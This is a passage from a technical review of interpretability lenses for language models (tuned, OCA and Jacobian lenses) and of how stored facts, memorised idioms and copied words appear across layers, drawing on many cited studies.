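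This lens would also do well in the causal tests. If an experimenter sets the "France" flag to zero, the lens's probability for "Paris" falls to 49%, the same as for "Tokyo". The model's MLP block no longer receives a country, so the model's preference for "Paris" should fall too. Both depend on the flag in the same direction, although only the lens has computed the answer at this point.

An affine map can even do some arithmetic. Suppose that a vector holds two numbers, a and b, as plain quantities, and that the lens gives each candidate answer c the logit

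$$z_c = 2c\,(a+b) - c^2$$

For any fixed c, this score is an affine function of a and b. Among the candidates for c, the sum of a and b scores highest. With 4 and 17, for example, 21 scores 441, while 20 and 22 score 440 each. So the lens could add two numbers that the model had only stored, but it could not multiply two varying numbers held in this form, because a product is not an affine function of its factors.

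*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, requested by Anthropic and posted on LessWrong, gives the general reason. A regression from a middle layer to the last one finds the best prediction of the model's final state from the middle layer's current state. That prediction includes associated concepts that later layers would have computed. The same objection applies to the tuned lens, although it minimises KL divergence instead of the squared error of an ordinary regression.

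### Which facts an affine map can reach

The four-answer model was built to make the point, and real facts might not be so convenient. Some are. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied 47 relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument, mainly in the open model GPT-J. For each relation r, they looked for one affine map from the subject's middle-layer vector s to the model's final vector:

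$$\mathrm{LRE}_r(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

They calculated W_r, rather than training it, from how the model's final vector responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples. This calculation underestimates the size of the response, and the factor β corrects for that. They then applied the map to new subjects and counted how often its top token matched the model's.

For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. For capitals, it matched 84% to 87% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. Running the map in reverse also produced edits to a country's vector that made the model name a different capital 92% to 94% of the time. So for capitals, one matrix and one constant can often replace all the layers between the country and the answer.

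Affine maps work poorly for some other facts. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no affine map that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers for more than 6% of them.

Their evidence supports the France-to-Paris worry but doesn't fully establish it. They fitted a separate map for each relation, whereas a tuned lens has one map per layer for all text. Their maps may also have done less than it seems. When they applied the method to the subject's initial token vector, before any layers had run, it matched the model far less often. The early layers must therefore add something, which may well be the capital itself, stored among many other facts about France.

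More recent work favours that explanation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread on OLMo-3-7B, with a match of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They then built a readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", using no information about the relation to be tested. How highly this readout ranked the model's answers predicted how well the affine maps would work, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. They conclude that success depends largely on what the subject's vector already carries. They also point out a flaw in the scoring, which counts only the first token. When the model was asked where 91 people had studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them, and a map can match that token without identifying any university.

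If the vector for France already contains "Paris" along with other stored facts, the map only has to select the capital, not look it up. The model still has to make that selection in later layers, in response to the question, so a lens that selects "Paris" earlier has still performed a step that the model has not yet reached.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) give a more direct demonstration in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, using a map whose input doesn't include the question. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for the tense of many sentences and recorded its probabilities for "past", "present" and "future". Then they ran the model on the sentences alone and trained a linear map to reproduce those probabilities from the resulting vectors, using a KL loss like the tuned lens's. On new sentences, the average divergence was only about 0.02. The match was looser on Gemma-2-2B, at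 about 0.23. The task was easier than a tuned lens's, with one question and three possible answers, but the result shows that a map trained this way can supply both the missing question and its answer.

An answer may be readable even when the model does not give it. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time, but the affine map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time.

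### Early answers and missing steps

An early, stable answer under the tuned lens is therefore poor evidence of retrieval. By that layer, the model may have retrieved the answer, or it may only have gathered the information needed to compute it.

The absence of intermediate values is no better as evidence. Suppose that a model given (4 + 17) × 2 ends up almost certain of 42, and that some middle layer holds 21. A lens that splits its probability evenly between 21 and 42 has a loss of 1 bit, while a lens that shows only 42 has none. Training therefore discourages the lens from showing 21, the value that would point to computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to skip such steps in practice.

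Late answers are ambiguous too. A country's capital and a company's chief executive are both stored facts, but an affine map can often recover the capital and hardly ever the executive. That difference alone could make the capital appear in the trajectory many layers before the executive, and a rule based on timing would then mislabel the executive's name as computed.

Only experiments can show how many layers ahead of the logit lens the tuned lens can get, and the lead may be small. In Billa's experiments, the simpler corrected lens was only a few layers ahead of the logit lens, and some of that difference must be ordinary translation. A lead of that size would still matter when comparing trajectories that differ by a similar amount.

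### Letting the model finish the work

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also warn that a tuned lens may rely on directions that merely predict what later attention layers will add. Their alternative uses the model's own components for the remaining computation.

Their optimal constant attention lens, or OCA lens, keeps every later MLP block and replaces the output of every later attention layer, at the last token position, with a constant vector â. Starting from the real vector at layer ℓ, each later layer k computes

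$$\tilde h_k = \tilde h_{k-1} + \hat a_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(\tilde h_{k-1} + \hat a_k)$$

and the usual normalisation and unembedding follow. With attention held constant, nothing more from the rest of the prompt can reach the readout position after layer ℓ. Training chooses the constants that bring the result closest to the model's real output. At layer 24 of the largest GPT-2, that means 24 vectors of 1,600 numbers, or 38,400 in all, against 2.6 million for a tuned-lens translator. With so few numbers, and none that depend on the prompt, the constants have little room for a table of capitals.

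On this model, the OCA lens had a clearly lower loss than the tuned lens. Its loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35 of 48, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. When Li and Janson edited the middle vectors, the changes in the OCA lens's output also matched the changes in the model's output more closely at all layers, in both size and direction. When they had the model sort Wikipedia entries by topic, the best layer's readout beat the model's own answers by 18.0 percentage points with the OCA lens and by 2.9 with the tuned lens.

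The lower loss implies that by about layer 35 the readout position has usually received nearly all the information it needs from the rest of the prompt. It also implies that the later MLP blocks perform computations that an affine map can't reproduce, so the tuned lens can miss an answer that the model already has the information to produce.

It does not imply that the model has the answer by layer 35. In the four-answer model, the OCA lens would also show "Paris" at layer 15, because the lens runs the MLP block at layer 20. But the model's own MLP block now does the lookup, so the readout means specifically that the information at this position is enough for the remaining MLP blocks to produce the answer.

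That helps check one of the timing test's assumptions, that the work happens at the readout position. Suppose the logit lens first shows 42 at layer 25. If the OCA lens shows it from layer 10, the necessary information had reached that position by then, and the MLP blocks between those layers translated, looked up or calculated the answer there. If the OCA lens doesn't show 42 until layer 25 either, attention probably delivered something essential just before, perhaps the finished answer, and the place to look for 21 is an earlier token.

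## The Jacobian lens and a three-way comparison

The OCA lens runs the model's own later MLP blocks, so it also performs steps the model has not yet reached. To find intermediate values, a lens should translate what a layer already contains without computing anything further. The Jacobian lens is an attempt to do this. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and compared it with the logit lens and the tuned lens.

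### A derivative averaged over contexts

Suppose someone adds a very small vector to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, then runs the remaining layers. The final-layer vector at that position changes slightly, and so do those at later positions, because attention carries the effect forward. If the added vector is small enough, doubling it doubles the change. The Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final-layer vector changes with entry j of the vector at layer ℓ.

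The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. A push towards "France" may favour "Paris" in a question about capitals and "French" in a question about languages. To remove such differences, Gurnee and colleagues average over many contexts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. The uses of "France" vary between contexts and should largely cancel out. In most contexts, though, a stronger "France" makes the model more likely to say "France" sooner or later, and that part survives. The readout then works like the other lenses:

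$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

The lens has no training objective. Most of the compute it needs goes to one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the residual stream. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found intermediate values better than both other lenses with as few as 10 prompts. This small number is less surprising given that a single 128-token sequence contains 8,256 pairs of a position with itself or a later one.

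The lens also gives each token a direction in the middle layer, which researchers can use for interventions. If u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, its direction is J_ℓᵀu. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes this as the steepest direction across contexts, meaning that a small push along it raises the token's score more, on average, than a push of the same size in any other direction.

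### A small push and a regression

Like a regression, the tuned lens can show "Paris" early because vectors containing "France" and "capital wanted" usually lead to that answer. The Jacobian lens instead measures what the model would be more likely to output if "France" were slightly stronger. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that such a small change leaves the model's nonlinear components in their current state, so it doesn't trigger further lookups or associations.

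A component that works like a switch shows how a regression differs from an averaged derivative. Suppose that a quantity x at layer 15 is 1 if the prompt asks for the capital of France and 0 otherwise. A later component adds nothing to the logit of "Paris" when x is below 0.4, adds 8 when x is above 0.6, and rises linearly in between. If x is 0 in half the prompts and 1 in the other half, a regression line rises by 8 from one group to the other, so it reproduces the lookup. The averaged derivative misses the lookup because a small change in x around 0 or 1 doesn't affect the component's output, which makes the derivative zero in both groups.

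This depends on how the values are distributed, as Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, make clear. They apply a known identity from statistics. Write f for the function that the later layers compute. If the middle-layer vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

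The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression. If x in the example were Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, about 16% of its values would fall on the steep part of the switch, and the averaged derivative and the regression slope would both be about 6.3. The derivative can avoid the lookup only because real activations are not Gaussian.

Even then, it may not avoid every lookup. In the four-answer model of the previous section, suppose the MLP block adds this amount to the logit of "Paris":

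$$16 \times \max(0,\ \text{France} + \text{capital wanted} - 1.5)$$

When the question asks for the capital of France, both flags are 1 and the block adds 8. A small increase in either flag then raises the logit at a rate of 16. The rate is zero for the other three questions, so the average over all four is 4 for each flag. If the Jacobian lens had been averaged over only these questions, it would have learned 4 × France + 4 × capital wanted, the same table that the tuned lens learned. In a broad sample of text, questions about the capital of France are rare, so this term almost disappears. Part of the effect that the review attributes to the derivative therefore comes from the variety of the prompts.

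### Three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues number the model's layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of its depth. One of their prompts has the answer "red", which the model can reach only by first identifying Mars. The three lenses gave different trajectories:

| Lens | Top readouts |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
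| Tuned | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

"Mars" did appear further down the tuned lens's ranking in some layers. On a prompt containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence, the logit lens gave mostly noise, and the Jacobian lens showed a coherent series of intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate how the other lenses fail, so they are weak evidence of how often those lenses fail.

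Their systematic test is better evidence. It used six sets of prompts, covering two-step facts, associations, other languages, the order of arithmetic operations, rhymes in poetry, and typos. For each prompt, the researchers knew in advance a single-token word that the model should work out on the way, and that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. They applied each lens at one chosen position and calculated pass@k, the share of these words that appeared among the top k tokens at any layer. If 30 of 50 words reach the top 10 at any layer, pass@10 is 60%. They then varied k and scored each lens by the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that always ranking the word first would score 1.

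The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and associations and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. In those two sets, the readout position was a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little about what the model is computing.

Pass@k counts a single appearance of the target word at any layer as a success and doesn't penalise irrelevant words. It is a fair way to compare lenses on the same test, but a high score doesn't mean that someone who didn't already know the target word would recognise it in the readout.

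The Jacobian lens's directions also had the largest effects on the model. On two-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as erasing either other lens's direction for that word. Swapping one intermediate word for another redirected the answer more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other two, in all three sizes of Claude tested.

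### The best predictor of the output

The ranking reversed when Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens predicted it best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

Training discourages the tuned lens from showing "Mars" for the same reason it discourages 21 when the answer is 42. The lens seems to use early signals of the next token's type to predict the most likely token of that type. Once those signals indicate a colour, "red" is a reasonable guess even if nothing in the layer identifies Mars yet. An early correct answer under the tuned lens may therefore be a guess based on token type rather than a retrieved fact. A question with a less common answer, such as turquoise, would help distinguish the two.

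In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from its constant. Apart from the constant, the two lenses assign tokens nearly the same directions in these layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, give further evidence that agreement with the output is a poor test of a lens. They refitted the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba with 64 layers. Across 39 layers, the Jacobians of different prompts differ so much that they largely cancel out when averaged, and the readout matched the model's top token only 2% of the time. The same lens still recovered "Italy" on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot".

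They found the opposite case in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its 48 layers four times in succession. A map between two of these loops preserved the whole residual-stream vector better than the Qwen map did, with a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45 compared with 0.19, but it did not preserve "Italy". Because this comparison follows a single concept, it shows that a map can preserve the vector better without preserving the concept, but not how often this happens.

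### Present and future words

The Jacobian lens also differs from the tuned lens in that its average includes later positions. This matters for stored facts, since a model may retrieve "basketball" at the name "Michael Jordan" long before it outputs the word. The logit lens and the tuned lens both predict the next token, which is unlikely to be "basketball" there, while the Jacobian lens also captures effects on later tokens.

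According to the review, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly in Anthropic's tests, so most of the full Jacobian lens's advantage comes from later positions. The restricted versions still did better than the tuned lens, so the tuned lens's failure cannot be due only to its focus on the next token.

Yan and colleagues found a smaller role for later positions in Qwen3-8B. They counted the layer-position combinations where a known intermediate appeared in the top ten tokens. The average was 18.7 for the full lens, 17.1 when the lens used only effects on the current position, and 15.0 when it used only effects on later positions. Keeping only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects raised the average to 22.1, which suggests that the other pairs mostly add noise. They did not include the logit lens in this comparison.

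The choice of lens changes a trajectory more at some token positions than at others. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google, questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. At the city's name, the state typically entered the Jacobian lens's top five tokens at layer 7 and the logit lens's at layer 22. At the last token of the prompt, it entered at layer 23 for the Jacobian lens and layer 25 for the logit lens. Someone who read the trajectory only at the last token would see little difference between the lenses, and would not learn that the logit lens misses the early appearance of "Texas" at "Dallas".

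Zahedi and colleagues also found that the lenses' directions suit different interventions. They gave the model five examples of countries and their capitals, followed by a new country, such as France. They then used each lens's directions to replace the new country with another, such as Japan, at the country's position. The model gave the replacement country's capital in 73% of cases with the Jacobian lens's directions at their best layer, and in 2% with the logit lens's directions at the same layer. But when they pushed the last token directly towards another country's capital, the logit lens's direction worked in at least 90% of cases from layer 7 onwards, while the Jacobian lens's direction did so only from layer 28. The Jacobian lens's directions represent words for use in later processing, so they are a poor way to make the model say a word immediately.

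### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. The bands' names draw on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which many brain processes share access to a small store of information.

| Layers | Band | Typical readout of the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 38 | Sensory | Mostly noise |
| About 38 to 92 | Workspace | Concepts that often persist across neighbouring tokens, including intermediate values |
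| About 92 to 100 | Motor | The next token |

Several measurements changed at roughly the same layers. The geometry of the lens's token directions was similar within each band and different between bands. From about layer 38, readouts concentrated on a few tokens and began to persist from one position to the next. Next-token accuracy rose slowly through the workspace and then steeply in the last few layers. The steep rise fits the earlier finding that memorised and unmemorised text both show a late jump.

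All these measurements use the lens, so the noise in the early layers could come from the model or the lens. An experiment that did not use the lens gives some support to the boundary near layer 38. The researchers replaced the input vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In the early layers, the model's internal state varied fairly smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From around layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other. Something changes at that depth, but the experiment doesn't show that the earlier layers contain no intermediate values.

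The lens may miss content in early layers. Yan and colleagues found that its linear approximation is less accurate the further a layer is from the output. In Ouro, a lens aimed at the final layer showed only punctuation in the first three loops. When Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens aimed at the end of each loop, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onwards. Ordinary transformers have no loops, but the result shows that a layer can hold content even when a lens shows none. The early boundary may also differ between models, since "Texas" became readable at "Dallas" about a fifth of the way through Gemma.

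The scoring rule for a readout can also change the layer at which a value seems to appear. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.6-27B represented the language of a passage when a task required it, by comparing readouts from that task with readouts from a control task that did not need the language. The difference was largest at layer 26 when measured by percentile rank, but at layer 41 when measured by the logarithm of the rank. Percentiles hardly distinguish a token ranked 1st from one ranked 25th in a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, whereas logarithms spread these top ranks out. To claim that one value appears before another, researchers therefore need to score both with the same rule, and preferably show that the order holds under more than one.

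### What the lens cannot name

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can only show single tokens. It showed "phot" for "photosynthesis" and "black" in a scenario about blackmail. This limit depends partly on the tokenizer. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and the review reports that phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens for ambiguous sentences. Claude may represent something similar but have no single token for the lens to show.

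As a possible extension, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it. The researchers averaged the model's internal state just before the word, then looked for the direction that best separated that word from others. This lens worked about as well on long words as on short ones, and it performed comparably to the Jacobian lens on single-token intermediates.

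That result complicates the case against regression, because the template lens also relies on correlations with the model's upcoming output. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, but it still recovered many intermediate concepts. Correlation with the output seems to make skipping more likely, but not to make intermediate values unreadable.

Even a single-token word may be hard to detect with the Jacobian lens if it has many meanings. In Gemma, the lens ranked a country first or second at the country's own position from layer 1. At layer 4, it ranked the words in antonym and translation tasks only around 200th at their own positions. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, because a name has much the same effect in every context, while the effects of a word such as "flat", with 24 listed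 senses, vary so much that they are lost in the average.

A list of words also leaves out how they relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear in one readout, the model may have linked the number to the animal, or it may only have activated all three.

Some intermediate values may never appear in the Jacobian lens. When Claude continued a passage with lines of roughly fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have been tracking their length. But number tokens were essentially absent from the lens unless the researchers asked for the character count or the count's first letter.

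Mazaheri found a similar gap between what a model represents and what the lens shows. In each of four models from different families, the language of the passage was more visible in the Jacobian lens when the task required it. But in Qwen3.6-27B, even when the task did not require the language, a simple trained classifier identified it from the residual stream 57.5% of the time, compared with 9% when Mazaheri shuffled the labels. So with this lens too, a missing intermediate value is only weak evidence of retrieval.

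### Replications

The most direct independent test came with the review, which Anthropic had requested. The reviewer and two students refitted the lens on Qwen3.6-27B using 25 prompts and had to build new test sets suited to that model. The results for other languages and typing errors replicated. Scores for associations were low, but the reviewer counted that result as a success because only one word per prompt was scored as correct and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. The layer bands were less distinct than in Claude, with perhaps four or five blocks instead of three.

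The results most relevant to computation were weaker. The tests of poetry and arithmetic failed, which the reviewer thought could reflect experimental error or a less capable model. For two-step facts, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the final answer always had more. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. The reviewer still accepted the paper's central claims, mainly because of the experiments on Claude, but expected the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. The lens is therefore better for suggesting hypotheses about intermediate values than for testing them.

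Other comparisons have found smaller differences between the lenses. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied both to the language model Minerva-7B to look for words that the model represented but suppressed in its output. In the workspace band, the Jacobian lens found such words in 25 of 125 cases and the logit lens in 21. The Jacobian lens did better in all four cases where the lenses differed, but a difference this small could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

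The replication on GPT-2, in which the logit lens did better at every layer, mainly tested how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens also does badly on that measure in Claude, so its poor result on GPT-2 doesn't contradict Anthropic's results. A second test is stronger evidence against the Jacobian lens, because at layer 9 it was also worse at predicting the next few tokens of the text, although it averages over effects on later positions. The gap was about 8 to 9 nats, equivalent to probabilities several thousand times lower. Neither test included a known intermediate value, and GPT-2 may be too small to form many. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for another lens to correct.

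## How stored facts, memorised phrases and copied words appear across layers

Under the timing test, a retrieved answer should become readable in an early layer and stay readable. Stored facts, memorised phrases and words copied from the prompt are fairly clear cases of retrieval, so they are a good check on whether retrieval produces that trajectory. Much of the evidence comes from applying the logit lens to GPT-2, where it works unusually well.

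### How a fact reaches the end of the sentence

Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model should continue with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how the largest GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J complete sentences like this. They used about 1,200 queries per model, all of which the model answered correctly. Each query had a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by). They describe three steps:

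1. In the early and middle layers, MLP blocks add information about the subject at its last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last token reads from the subject's position and extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling the MLP blocks' additions at this position in ten consecutive early layers reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention's additions reduced it by less than 30%.

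To test the other two steps, they prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several consecutive layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

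Geva and colleagues also decoded what each attention layer added at the last token, separately from the rest of the residual stream. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one of these additions had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. When attention supplied the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so attention was doing more than copying a finished result. Each attention layer adds together the outputs of several heads, which have separate weights. In 30.2% of the cases where attention supplied the answer, the weights of at least one head linked the subject to that answer. Recalling a single fact may therefore involve one lookup in the early MLP blocks and another in a late attention head.

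A lens at the last token cannot show "Apple" until attention moves it to that position, so a pure lookup can appear as a sudden, late answer. Decoding at the subject's position would reveal related words much earlier, but someone who didn't already know the answer would be unlikely to notice a token ranked 1,000th.

Other models may store and load facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLP blocks in GPT-type models, but found that attention mattered more than MLP blocks in Qwen-based models. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traced the paths by which individual facts enter the representation of a name, and found that the layers involved are partly redundant. If several layers can load the same fact, retrieval may not happen at any single layer, even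 at the subject's position.

### Poland, then Warsaw

A lookup can even produce a readable word before the answer, which counts as a sign of computation under the timing test. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked models for a country's capital after an example question about another country, and applied the logit lens at the last token. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, the top token was "Poland" for several layers and then switched abruptly to "Warsaw". In a second version, the prompt also stated the capital, so the model could copy it.

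| Layer | Capital must be recalled | Capital is in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St |
| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16 to 18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19 to 23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

Merullo and colleagues call the stages argument formation, function application and saturation. First the subject of the question becomes the top token, then an update replaces it with the answer, and after that the top token stays the same. They found this sequence in models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters. The switch to the answer typically happens about two thirds of the way through the layers.

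The question already contains "Poland", so "Poland" is not an intermediate value. Anyone looking for signs of computation should first check whether the word that appears in the layers before the answer is also in the prompt. The bridge entity in a two-fact question would pass this check, because the question doesn't state it.

The update itself is harder to classify. In the Warsaw example, the MLP block at layer 19 makes the switch by adding a vector to the residual stream. Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and substituted it for the outputs of the MLP blocks in layers 18 to 23 while the model processed a meaningless repeating list such as "table mug free China". The list contained no request for a capital, but "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across countries, the average rank of the right capital improved from about 10th to about 3rd, and it came first 21.3% of the time.

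One vector that works for many countries resembles a small procedure more than a table with an entry for each country. But the vector contains no information about which country the prompt names, so the pairing of China with Beijing must come from how the model represents the two names. Using these learned pairings is still a form of retrieval. Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital.

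They do not settle how their mechanism relates to the one Geva and colleagues describe, in which attention usually supplies the answer. Both mechanisms can make the answer appear late and abruptly at the last token.

### The same model, early and late

*Darkness Visible* gives one example of a fact that appears early in its 12-layer model and one that appears late. After "Abraham", the top token is "Lincoln" from layer 0 onwards. In a prompt about the speed of light, the right completion, "second", becomes the top token only at layer 11, the last one. Both look like recall, so a rule that used timing to separate recall from computation would misclassify one of them. The timing may differ because "Lincoln" follows from the preceding word alone, whereas "second" probably depends on words further back, which attention must first bring to the last position.

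The tokens of a single answer can become readable at different layers. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on four models to follow facts whose answers take up to three tokens, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty. The first token became readable at much later layers than the second and third. They conclude that choosing the start of an answer takes more computation than continuing it. But once "New" is in the text, "York" is likely to follow even if the statue isn't mentioned, so its early readout may reflect the common phrase more than the fact. Trajectories for the first token of one answer and the second token of another are therefore not comparable.

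### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A model can give a correct answer without recalling a fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure called PRISM that collects separate sets of examples for these possibilities. They built the sets individually for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models because models differ in what they have memorised.

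They then applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs. The first run processes the prompt normally. The second corrupts the subject's input vectors, which lowers the answer's probability. The third repeats the corrupted run but restores one internal state from the normal run. If corruption lowers the probability from 80% to 20% and restoring the state raises it to 50%, that state has recovered half of the loss.

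| Type of prediction | How PRISM selects examples | Restored states with the largest effect in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences whose next word isn't a name or number | Last token, late layers |
| Guesswork | An answer of the right type that rarely recurs when the question is reworded | Last token, late layers |
| Heuristics | Confident answers about invented subjects that match a known bias | No clear peak |
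| Exact recall | Correct, confident answers about well-known subjects, with no detected shortcut | Subject's last token, MLP blocks in middle layers |

PRISM counts an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. The model cannot have memorised facts about the invented subjects, so if it confidently places one of them in South Korea, it must be relying on something like the form of the name.

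Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture of 330 recalled facts, 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses. The average had the same peak in the middle layers as exact recall, although 67% of the sample was heuristic answers and guesses. For example, if restoring a state recovers 30% of the loss for recalled facts and 5% for everything else, the average over the mixture is about 13%, which still stands out. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that every answer was recalled.

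This matters for earlier work, which mostly selected queries by whether the model answered correctly. GPT-2 XL correctly answers 1,209 queries in CounterFact, a common dataset that Geva and colleagues also drew on. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these queries probably involve heuristics, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

Repeating the attention-blocking experiment on different sets of examples strengthened the account of exact recall in one respect. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by 80% for recalled facts, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. It had little effect on heuristic answers, which seemed to come from MLP blocks at the last token. A readout of the whole residual stream could show the answer appearing late in both cases, so distinguishing recall from heuristics requires decoding the attention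 and MLP additions individually or blocking the attention.

A small neural network trained on the causal tracing results told the four types apart 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The labels are imperfect, however, since Saynova and colleagues found questionable examples that their filters had missed. The results also changed with how probable the model's answers were, and the network relied on interventions, which carry more information than a prediction trajectory.

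### Memorised idioms

Idioms avoid some of these difficulties. Someone who has never seen the phrase "make a mountain out of a molehill" could hardly guess its last word. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, collected 814 English idioms of at least four words, after removing those whose ending a model could guess from part of the phrase or from a similar word in it. GPT-2 Medium completed 364 of them correctly. The researchers compared these with the idioms it got wrong and with short passages from Wikipedia, tracking the token the model finally chose across its layers.

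Predictions for memorised idioms developed in two phases. First, the chosen token rose through the ranking while its probability stayed close to zero. In the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, the token was near the top by about layer 20, but its probability was still below 10%. The probability then rose steeply, to more than 60% at the final layer. For the other texts, the two phases were less distinct and the final probability was around 20%.

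Whether a memorised ending appears early depends on the measure. Its rank improves in the first half of the network, but a 50% probability threshold would place it in the second half. In GPT-2 Medium, the memorised endings also started at a worse rank, about 6,000 compared with 3,000 for the other texts. Haviv and colleagues suggest that local patterns such as common word pairs help ordinary predictions in early layers, while an idiom's ending depends on the whole phrase.

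Their intervention suggests that the early layers are important. They removed most of the small contributions that make up an MLP block's output, in up to three consecutive layers of GPT-2 Medium, and checked whether the idiom's ending changed. The effect fell sharply over the first ten layers, and removals in the upper layers rarely changed the ending. Removals in the first layer changed every ending, but that may have little to do with memory, since Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia also predicts ordinary text badly without its first layer. The experiment used only memorised idioms, so it doesn't show that early layers matter more for them than for other text.

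A larger gap in the comparison is that none of the groups consisted of computed answers. Simple classifiers trained on the trajectories separated memorised from other predictions with 77% to 85% accuracy, but most of the contrast is between high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. A confidently computed sum might go through the same two phases, so the phases may be a sign of confidence more than of memory.

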